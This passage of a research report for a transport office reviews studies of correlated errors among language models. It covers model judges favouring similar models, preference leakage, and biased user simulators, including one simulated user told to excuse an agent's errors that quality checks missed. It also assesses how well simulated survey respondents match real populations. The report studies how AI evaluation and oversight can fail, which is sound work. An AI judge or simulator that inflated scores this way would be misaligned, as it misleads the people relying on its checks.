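people. On the first dataset, J was about 0.454 and E was 0.197, so 32 models were worth 2.3 people. On the other two, they were worth 3.8 and 3.4. Doubling the panel to 64 models would add only about 0.1, according to the researchers' extrapolation. A different panel of 32, which labelled online comments as toxic or not, was worth 1.5 people.

Anyone who wants to know how a city is divided would learn very little from that. However, each model gave one label of its own rather than answering as 100 different residents, so this wasn't a test of simulated populations.

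| Study | Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | Inferences from short texts | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models | Better of two replies | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 7 models × 3 prompts | Claims about products | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | Inferences from short texts | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models, different panel | Toxic comments | 0.58 | 1.7 |

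The correlations for the two panels of 32 come from applying the same formula in reverse to their vote counts. The votes in the last column concern right and wrong verdicts, so they differ from the number of people each panel is equivalent to.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Only four models beat the majority vote, and without an answer key nobody can be sure which four. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help.

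Asking one model the same question many times is even less useful. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. On these, when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. In a further check, two of three Claude models shared wrong answers with the GPT models more often than chance would predict. This evidence is thin. Ding calls the check exploratory, and even the main comparisons each used only about 180 GPQA questions.

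### Why do models make the same mistakes?

The explanation matters to the office because if models learn their mistakes from the same text, a simulator from another company will probably make those mistakes too. If the answer keys are faulty, the models are less alike than they seem.

Errors in a test's answer key can make models' mistakes look more similar than they are. Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and err independently. If the key is wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, both models will usually lose marks on those questions for giving the right answer, and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.25. Manrique and colleagues found one such question after several rounds of expert review. It had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and 14 of the 15 models got the question wrong.

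Having few human labels per item has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues cut the number of human labels in the study of 32 judges from 100 per item to five, one measure of the panel's diversity fell by a fifth to a third. The models' answers had not changed, but the same sampling error now affected every model's result. Poor answer keys can't fully explain the similarity, though. On items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

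Some questions may also have one wrong option that appeals to almost everybody. The models in the Colombian study tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and chose a concrete option instead. Ding shuffled the options on GPQA and found that part of the models' confidence depended on an option's place in the list. Kohli adjusted for the difficulty of each item, which explained at most 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset and no more than about a third on any dataset. This adjustment is incomplete because Kohli judged difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a question that is easy for people but hard for models would count as easy.

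Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong options more directly. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer, and adjusted the pair's shared failures for this effect. They then tested whether models that write similarly also fail in similar ways.

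To measure how alike two models write, they collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) is the length of both texts compressed together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance is small when the compressor can reuse patterns from one text to shorten the other. Tieman and Markou also corrected this distance for texts that merely contain the same characters in the same proportions.

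Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer failures on ten separate benchmarks. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.22, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval excluded zero on only four. Shared failure beyond the expected level fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

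So the options that every model tends to pick don't fully explain why some pairs resemble each other. But the relationship is weak. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks, and the compression distance doesn't show whether a resemblance comes from training text, human feedback or the models' settings.

The office worries most about overlapping training text as a cause of shared mistakes, but outsiders can't easily test this because most companies don't publish what they train on. In the Colombian study, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and Manrique and colleagues attribute this shared gap to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. A new kind of road charge raises the same problem, because neither the adviser nor the simulator will have read how anyone reacted to it.

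Kohli found that models from rival companies share almost as many errors as related models do. This also fits with overlapping training text, but it fits equally well with some questions being hard for all models. Manrique and colleagues argue that capability matters more than lineage, because Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their comparison counts shared right answers as well as shared wrong ones, so the best models would look alike even if they never made the same mistake.

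Either training on another model's outputs or an undisclosed common parent model could explain the almost identical errors of text-unicorn and Palmyra. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's outputs varied less than its training data, especially when the model had been trained on human feedback. Ding suggests that such training can make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more accurate. Both findings concern one model at a time, so neither shows that human feedback makes different companies' models resemble each other. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train several models on separate texts, keep everything else equal and compare their errors.

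### Does this hold for advice?

None of them compared the policies or strategies that several models recommended, either. The closest is Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment, in which 20 models rated the fit between 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the gap between a model's rating and their own as its error. These errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies, higher than in any of the judge panels. The correlation was not clearly different between models from the same company. The true correlation may be lower, because an odd rating by the researchers shifts every model's error in the same direction.

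Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20 per cent figure isn't a count of mistakes. But it does show how little 20 models can differ on a decision that calls for judgement.

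A more varied set of models did not always lead to better hiring, though. In a second simulation, with one vacancy per employer, when employers used the latest model from each company, they did best at hiring the applicants whom the researchers had rated highly. Those models were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

Models also resemble one another when they write freely. Tieman and Markou found that answers to the open-ended prompts were highly similar in meaning across all 703 pairs of models, and the degree of similarity varied little between pairs. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's responses were. Policy recommendations are probably similar across models too, but that is an inference, and similar advice can still be good. A proper study would compare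 how much recommendations vary among models with how much they vary among human planners.

Until somebody measures r on policy questions, the office has to use a value measured on other tasks. Suppose the adviser and the simulator are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their correlation is 0.4, which is typical of judges from different companies, an answer they agree on has an 87 per cent chance of being right. With the résumé figure of 0.65, the chance is 84 per cent. The office should probably use a value closer to the résumé figure, because rating a candidate takes more judgement than checking a product description, and predicting how a city will react to a new charge takes even more.

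## What do biased model judges tell us about simulated publics?

A simulator that votes on the adviser's plan is in effect grading it, and may grade too generously if it shares the adviser's mistakes. There is little direct evidence on this for policy plans, but researchers have extensively studied a simpler case, in which one model judges another's answers.

### Are a model's own answers simply better?

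Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. The main finding of an early study is its title, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Leaderboards that use a model judge often leave the judge out of the ranking, on the assumption that this removes the problem.

A model that ranks its own answers first isn't always biased, though, because its answers may be the best. To detect self-preference, a researcher needs another measure of quality, such as human ratings or an answer key. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a critical survey of model judges in search technology, cites studies suggesting that GPT-4 can favour systems built on GPT-4 even when human assessors see no meaningful difference in quality. The survey attributes this to familiarity, because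 a model judge tends to give higher scores to text it would have been likely to write.

### Measuring how alike two models are

If judges favour the familiar, they may also favour other models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with an answer key in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their similarity measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is designed not to count two good models as alike merely because both are usually right. It uses multiple-choice questions and has three steps.

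The first step is to calculate observed agreement, c_obs, which is how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, the calculation multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions is c_obs.

The second step is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same quality. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and each question has k options, then

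c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers agreement on the right option. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The last step expresses the excess agreement as a share of the most that is possible:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.6 on ten-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. If the models agree 60 per cent of the time, CAPA is about 0.36. On yes-or-no questions, if two models are equally accurate and each puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA equals the error correlation r from the congestion-charge calculation.

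An older measure, error consistency, counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the models chose different wrong options. CAPA distinguishes between different wrong options and takes account of confidence, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options counts as close to one split 49 to 51. But its chance baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, so when a trick question leads every model to the same wrong option, CAPA counts that as similarity between the models.

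### Judges favour models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of hard problems in 14 fields. They put each question to 39 models twice, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

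All nine judges gave the highest scores to the models most similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Better answers explain part of this, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy fixed, the correlations fell but remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring these shows that similarity accounts for 12 to 42 per cent of the variation in scores that accuracy doesn't explain.

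In one case, the bias reversed a ranking. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was right 51 per cent of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 67 per cent.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after human recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. Their experiment would produce the same pattern even if the judge had no preference for familiar prose, because the inflation that Kim and colleagues described gives a higher score to whichever of two equally accurate models shares more of the judge's mistakes. Holding accuracy fixed therefore doesn't separate the two effects. The difference matters to the transport office because rewriting the adviser's plan in neutral language could address a preference for familiar prose, but not a false assumption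 about van drivers that both models share.

The results are also correlations. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

To see whether similarity grows with ability, they then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency on a different leaderboard, so it is probably not specific to one test. If an office upgrades both its adviser and its simulator, the simulator may therefore become a less independent check on the adviser, even though both models have improved.

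Goel and colleagues also tested what a dissimilar model can contribute by training stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points from 75.1 per cent, and it rose more on tasks where the two models had initially differed more. The stronger models also learned to answer some questions that the weaker model got right but a strong model trained on the true answers got wrong. If advice works the same way, an adviser will learn more from the objections of a simulator that is unlike it.

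### When the judge has already shaped the work

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models that learned from its outputs or from those of related models. Leaving the judge's own answers out of the ranking doesn't fix this. A company might train an adviser on thousands of plans written by an older model, and the office might then choose that older model to play its residents. The two products could have different names and owners. Dietz and colleagues warn that this kind of contamination can happen even when the people who build a system and the people who evaluate it work separately.

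Dietz and colleagues measured an extreme case, in which the same tool both improved search results and scored them. The tool, Umbrela, uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is. They used it to reorder the results from each system entered in a 2024 search competition, and human assessors' ratings showed that the results improved. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, its scores and the human ratings put 18 per cent of pairs of systems in opposite orders, more than twice the rate for the original results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors.

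Similarly, the discount for low earners may well have improved the congestion charge, even though the rise in approval from 54 to 61 per cent is poor evidence that it did. The leak from training on a related model's outputs should be smaller than in the Umbrela case, where the link was direct.

Some developers now use a judge model from another company. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a small Qwen model to talk with people who have dementia, using a simulated patient. A larger Qwen model judged the conversations during training, so they switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final scores. This guards against a judge giving higher scores to the style of models from its own family. It can't correct flaws in the simulated patient, whose changing distress and resistance supplied part of the training signal. If that patient calms down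 more easily than a real one, the caregiver model may have learned to do too little, and the new judge would score only how well it handled an easy patient.

### When a model plays the user

Tests of customer-service agents come closer to a simulated public, because a language model plays the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the simulated customer has a goal, such as returning an item, and the agent has to achieve it by talking to the customer and using a shop's database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. The simulated customer doesn't rate the agent, so it can affect the result only through what it says and when it stops.

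*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate varied by almost nine percentage points. The later *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did the same with GPT-5.5 as the agent and also included a figure for real customers.

| Study | Agent | Who played the customer | Agent's success rate |
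|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Three leading commercial models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | 48.7% |
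| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.6% |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Real people | 63.6% |

GPT-4o did no better with itself as the customer than with most other models. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that using the same model for both roles may give steadier results, because the success rate then varied less between runs, but they made only three runs with each customer model. They also can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 made the tasks easier because it is more capable or because it had seen the test in training.

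They also recruited real customers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the 115 tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with itself as the customer. By design, its success rate with the simulated customer averaged 50 per cent across the levels. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent, but the gaps at some difficulty levels were larger and went in both directions. With real people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with the simulated customer, and 39 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

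Part of the first gap is a statistical effect, because a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. A difference between groups of people is harder to dismiss. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over the difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A city's simulator could likewise predict office workers fairly well and delivery drivers badly.

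The three leading models in Phan and colleagues' results came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one was GPT-5.5 itself. Their results were within two points of one another, but all were about 20 points higher than the result with real people. Phan and colleagues attribute this gap to the training that assistant models share, which makes them helpful and explicit, while real customers can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. An office that switched from one of these simulators to another, to avoid using a model related to its adviser, would have kept nearly all of the error.

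### Evidence that family matters less

If the main problem were that the judge and the simulated people share a lineage, switching to a judge from another model family should often change the result. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) checked this for a simulation of 3,000 Tokyo residents. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the residents' daily routines with those from rival simulators and rated CityReal's the most human-like. Because the residents also ran on an OpenAI model, the paper repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini-3.5 as the judge. CityReal still came first, with a modest lead over the runner-up.

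This makes it unlikely that CityReal won only because GPT-5 favoured its kind of routine. It is weaker evidence about family bias, since the rival simulators apparently ran on the same OpenAI model by default. If so, a judge biased towards OpenAI models would have raised every score, and a judge without that bias would have given lower scores in the same order. The comparison also included no routines from real people, so it couldn't show whether both judges overrate simulated ones.

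Phan and colleagues offer different evidence. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, a smaller model they had built to behave like real users, and then tested both agents with nine other models playing the user. With the newer GPT-5.6 as the user, the first agent trailed the second by 4.3 points, more than its average deficit of 3.4 points across all nine models. In this test, at least, training with one company's model gave the agent no visible advantage when a newer model from that company played the user.

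### From judge to resident

A model used as a judge assesses whether an answer is right or good, while a model simulating a resident predicts how a particular person would react to a plan. The effect of shared beliefs should carry over from judging to simulation with little change, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising or favouring the adviser's writing.

The effect of familiar wording depends on what the simulated residents read. In the basic version of Karten and colleagues' tax game, the workers respond to tax rates, so the planner's prose has little chance to influence them. In the version with elections, the workers read platforms that their own model wrote. Bougie and colleagues reduced the influence of style by having a third model, Llama-3.1 70B, rewrite all the routines before GPT-5 compared them. An office could have a staff member put every plan into the same plain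 format.

A persona might weaken self-preference. Developers ask a judge for its own assessment, but they tell a simulated entrepreneur to regard higher taxes as a punishment, which gives it a reason to oppose a tax rise whichever model proposed it. Whether the bias survives such instructions is an open question. Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. It called the result "perfect" both when one agent delivered the images and when another only supplied prompts for making them elsewhere.

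Model judges rate individual texts, so they can also miss errors in the proportions that a poll depends on. When Bougie and colleagues switched off the part of CityReal that fits the population to real statistics, GPT-5's rating of the residents' daily activities fell only from 4.56 to 4.43 out of 5, but a measure of the gap between simulated and surveyed time use across the population grew about fortyfold. A model judge's approval of individual simulated residents is therefore weak evidence that the simulated share in favour of a charge is accurate.

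### The missing experiment

To find out whether a simulated public favours advice from its own model family, researchers would have to test several advisers with several simulators and compare every result with real people's reactions. As of autumn 2026, no published experiment seems to have done this for policy advice. The studies by Seshadri and by Phan each varied the simulated customer for a single agent, so they can't show whether a simulator favours agents from its own family or responds favourably to all agents. According to Phan and colleagues, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different simulators and tested them on 283 people, but kept the assistant's training procedure fixed.

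Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring whether simulators favour agents from their own model family. They tested six simulators on the same nine agents and compared the resulting rankings with one based on real users' reactions, from about 1,000 sessions per agent. The best simulator put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as the real users. Another, built on Claude Sonnet 5, matched only 26, even though it reproduced general patterns of user behaviour more faithfully. The main results give one score for each simulator. Sorting the same data by the model families of the simulators and agents would give a first estimate of favouritism, but for tasks such as building web apps and designing logos rather than giving policy advice.

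Their study also shows why such a bias could go unnoticed. In a separate test, they told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of quality checks for simulated users all missed the bias. Comparing the results with a reference ranking of the agents did detect it. But when the bias affected only a tenth of the sessions, that comparison gave an unbiased set of sessions the better score only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

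A city could run a small version of the missing experiment with two advisers and two simulators, A and B, from unrelated families. Each adviser drafts several plans, a member of staff puts them all into the same format, and both simulators and a sample of residents respond to them. The approval rates might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Real residents |
|---|---|---|---|
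| Adviser A's plans | 62% | 58% | 45% |
| Adviser B's plans | 57% | 61% | 46% |

Adviser A's plans do four points better with simulator A, and adviser B's plans do four points better with simulator B. The average advantage from sharing a family is

[(62 − 58) + (61 − 57)] / 2 = 4 points.

This calculation doesn't use the real residents' answers, because differences in the quality of the two advisers' plans and in how highly the two simulators rate plans in general cancel out. The city could therefore measure family favouritism without interviewing anyone. But both simulators also overrate the plans by an average of 14 points, which the city can detect only by comparing their ratings with those of real residents. If simulated residents behave like the simulated customers in Phan and colleagues' test, this overrating will be much larger than the favouritism, and a city with a limited budget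 should spend it on interviews.

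## How do simulated people differ from real ones?

In that invented trial, both simulators overrated the plans by 14 points, an error that shifts results for the whole city in one direction. A simulated public can also get the average right but be wrong about how much residents disagree and who disagrees with whom. The transport office relies on those disagreements being accurate too, because its adviser rewrote the plan to please particular groups.

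### Early hopes and early doubts

Argyle and colleagues started the current wave of silicon sampling in 2023. For each real respondent to an American election survey, they gave GPT-3 a first-person description of someone with the same race, sex, age, ideology and party, and asked how that person would vote. Within broad groups, the simulated answers reproduced the survey's patterns. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups. Ziaei reports in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) that Santurkar's team found that models tuned on human feedback leaned left relative to these groups and poorly reflected some of them, such as people aged 65 and over.

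In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated averages could resemble those of a national survey even though the simulated answers varied less than real people's. The relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions also differed from the real ones, and some had the opposite sign. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, point out that Argyle and colleagues had mainly checked broad groups, so their success was weak evidence of accuracy for smaller ones.

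Later studies seem to contradict each other. Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found smaller differences between groups in simulations than in reality, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found much larger ones. Other researchers complain that the members of each simulated group are too alike.

### Two parts of the variance

These findings are easier to reconcile once we split the variation in people's answers into two parts. Suppose drivers and non-drivers, in equal numbers, rate the congestion charge from 0 to 10. Then

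total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group averages.

The first part measures how much drivers disagree with other drivers, and non-drivers with other non-drivers. The second measures how far apart the two groups are. Dividing the second part by the total gives the share of variation that group membership explains, which statisticians call η² (eta squared). These invented figures compare a real city with two simulations:

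| | Real city | Simulation with a wider gap | Simulation with a narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, drivers | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, non-drivers | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance within groups | 9 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance between groups | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variance | 10 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Share that driving explains | 10% | 69% | 50% |

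The charge has an average rating of 5 in all three cities. In the first simulation, people within each group are too alike and the groups are too far apart. These errors can occur together. In the second, the groups are closer together than in reality, but driving still explains five times as much of the variation because hardly any other variation is left. A high η² therefore doesn't prove that a simulation exaggerates the gap between groups, so researchers have to measure the gap itself.

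### How large are the two errors?

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Meta's Llama on questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave each model the demographic profile of a real respondent and asked for that person's answer.

Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation among real people and up to about 67 per cent in the models. The share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories, so an official who relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate the political divide.

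These are the most extreme cases. The median excess was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the survey, model and prompt. Part of this excess may come from the sample size, because Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question but took the human figures from the full surveys. If 100 people fall into seven categories that have no effect on their answers, the categories will still seem to explain about (7 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 6 per cent, of the variation. Small groups also make the gap between the highest and lowest group look wider, so the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically more than doubled this gap is probably an overestimate.

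Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoided this problem by comparing simulated and human samples of equal size. They also measured both parts of the variance. The table shows their results for 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, with the human value set to 1:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
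|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Two separate samples of real people differed by at most 20 per cent on any of these measures. All three models made both errors, and the most capable one made the largest errors. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, whereas the other two models answered them separately.

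Bang and colleagues also found that simulated voters' opinions on unrelated issues were too closely correlated, at 1.6 to 4.6 times the human level across three surveys. Real voters often hold a mixture of views that matches no party's programme, but the simulated voters mostly followed the party line. An office that asked them about road charges would therefore learn more about their party than about what voters think of the charges.

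A real person's profile is a poor guide to their individual answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their work. A regression on 11 facts about each employee, including age, education, position and sector, predicted that person's answers only 1.0 per cent better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. Chen and colleagues' models predicted an American's answers no better than a table of the most common answer for each type of person.

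Newer models may not match real people any better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines, using a score that combined several measures of how well the simulated sample matched the real one. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of the lines, and clearly higher in none.

### Do the groups add up?

In a real survey, the average of the subgroups' shares of support, weighted by subgroup size, must equal the share in the whole population. Li and colleagues tested whether this holds for simulated people. They asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and immigration, first with no persona and then with personas that specified sex, then race, education and religion as well.

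On abortion, GPT-4's main answer changed when the personas became more detailed. With up to three traits, its main answer was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the persona also included religion, its main answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. For women, GPT-4's match with the real answers was about 0.5 when the persona specified only their sex, but about 0.35 when the researchers added up the answers of the detailed personas. An office could therefore get a different majority by describing its residents in more detail.

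The immigration answers added up better, but largely because the models gave almost every group the same answer. Li and colleagues found that, on immigration, more than 95 per cent of respondents gave the same answer in about 30 per cent of real subgroups and in nearly all of those simulated by GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. On abortion, this happened in 40 per cent of real subgroups and 80 per cent of GPT-4's. Real subgroups are even more divided than these figures suggest, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per subgroup on average, and a subgroup with one respondent is always unanimous.

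The "Das Man" in the title is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases such as "they say". Li and colleagues argue that a persona prompt elicits what "one says" in a group, and that what one says about women isn't the sum of what one says about Catholic women, young women and other subgroups.

### Text about people, by other people

One explanation for these errors is that models learn from an unrepresentative set of writers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note that 37 per cent of the world's population has never been online. They add that writers rarely state their race, age or disability when writing about something else, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text by people who can see. A model prompted with that phrase may therefore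 produce a sighted person's idea of a blind person.

To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 Americans covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' text resembled more. When the question was what life is like for someone with a given identity, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

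They also tested replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", which often brought the answers closer to those of Black men and women themselves. This supports their explanation, because an author's name appears alongside the author's own text much more often than a group label does.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. This comparison is not quite fair, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, but measures based on wording also showed less variety. The models date from 2023, so the 2026 evidence better indicates how large the problem is now. Wang and colleagues' study is still useful because it shows that a simulated person can express an outsider's concerns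 instead of the person's own.

Outside the West, the errors can be larger. According to Ziaei, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to international surveys were most similar to opinions in places such as the United States and some European and South American countries. In Ziaei's own study of 12 countries, simulated Nigerians in the most accurate of 16 models had 11 per cent of the standard deviation of real Nigerians, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for the Western, rich and democratic countries.

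The Nigerian figure comes from six questions and from a model that Ziaei had trained further on survey data, so it doesn't describe every commercial model. A smaller family of Qwen models showed only a small gap between Western and other countries. Still, the most accurate model overall almost eliminated disagreement in one country, which an overall accuracy score would not have revealed.

Boelaert and colleagues found that models' errors were hard to predict and did not simply reproduce the views of one group. Unrepresentative training text therefore can't fully explain these errors, because it should make a model lean consistently towards the people who write most.

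### Training that favours one answer

Li and colleagues suggest that models give uniform answers because their training rewards accuracy. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes with probability q matches a randomly chosen member with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest when q = 1, so the model is most accurate if it always answers yes. Li and colleagues prove that, for any number of options, always giving the most common answer is the most accurate strategy.

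Pretraining doesn't reward accuracy in this sense, though. It rewards a model according to the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the text that actually came next. In the example, the average reward is

0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.6. A perfectly pretrained model would reproduce the 60–40 split in its text. Wang and colleagues blame flattening on this kind of training, but the formula doesn't support them. Instruction tuning is a likelier cause, because its examples and rewards usually favour a single good answer to each request.

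Ziaei tested Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of training that turned it into an assistant called Tulu 3. Before instruction tuning, the standard deviation of the model's answers within each country was 1.22 times the human value, so its answers varied too much. After the first stage, the standard deviation was 0.59 times the human value, while accuracy had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. Later stages barely changed the spread.

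*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that instruction tuning makes models worse at giving answers in the right proportions. The researchers told models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and ran each prompt 200 times. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to give the right proportions. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every training stage, the error rose from 0.24 before instruction tuning to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its first, second and third stages.

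They also added the changes from instruction tuning to the original model a quarter at a time, keeping the prompt the same. The error grew as they added more of the changes, and was higher still at 125 per cent. A Qwen model given a lot of extra training on text without instructions was no worse than the original. These comparisons used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ in the largest models.

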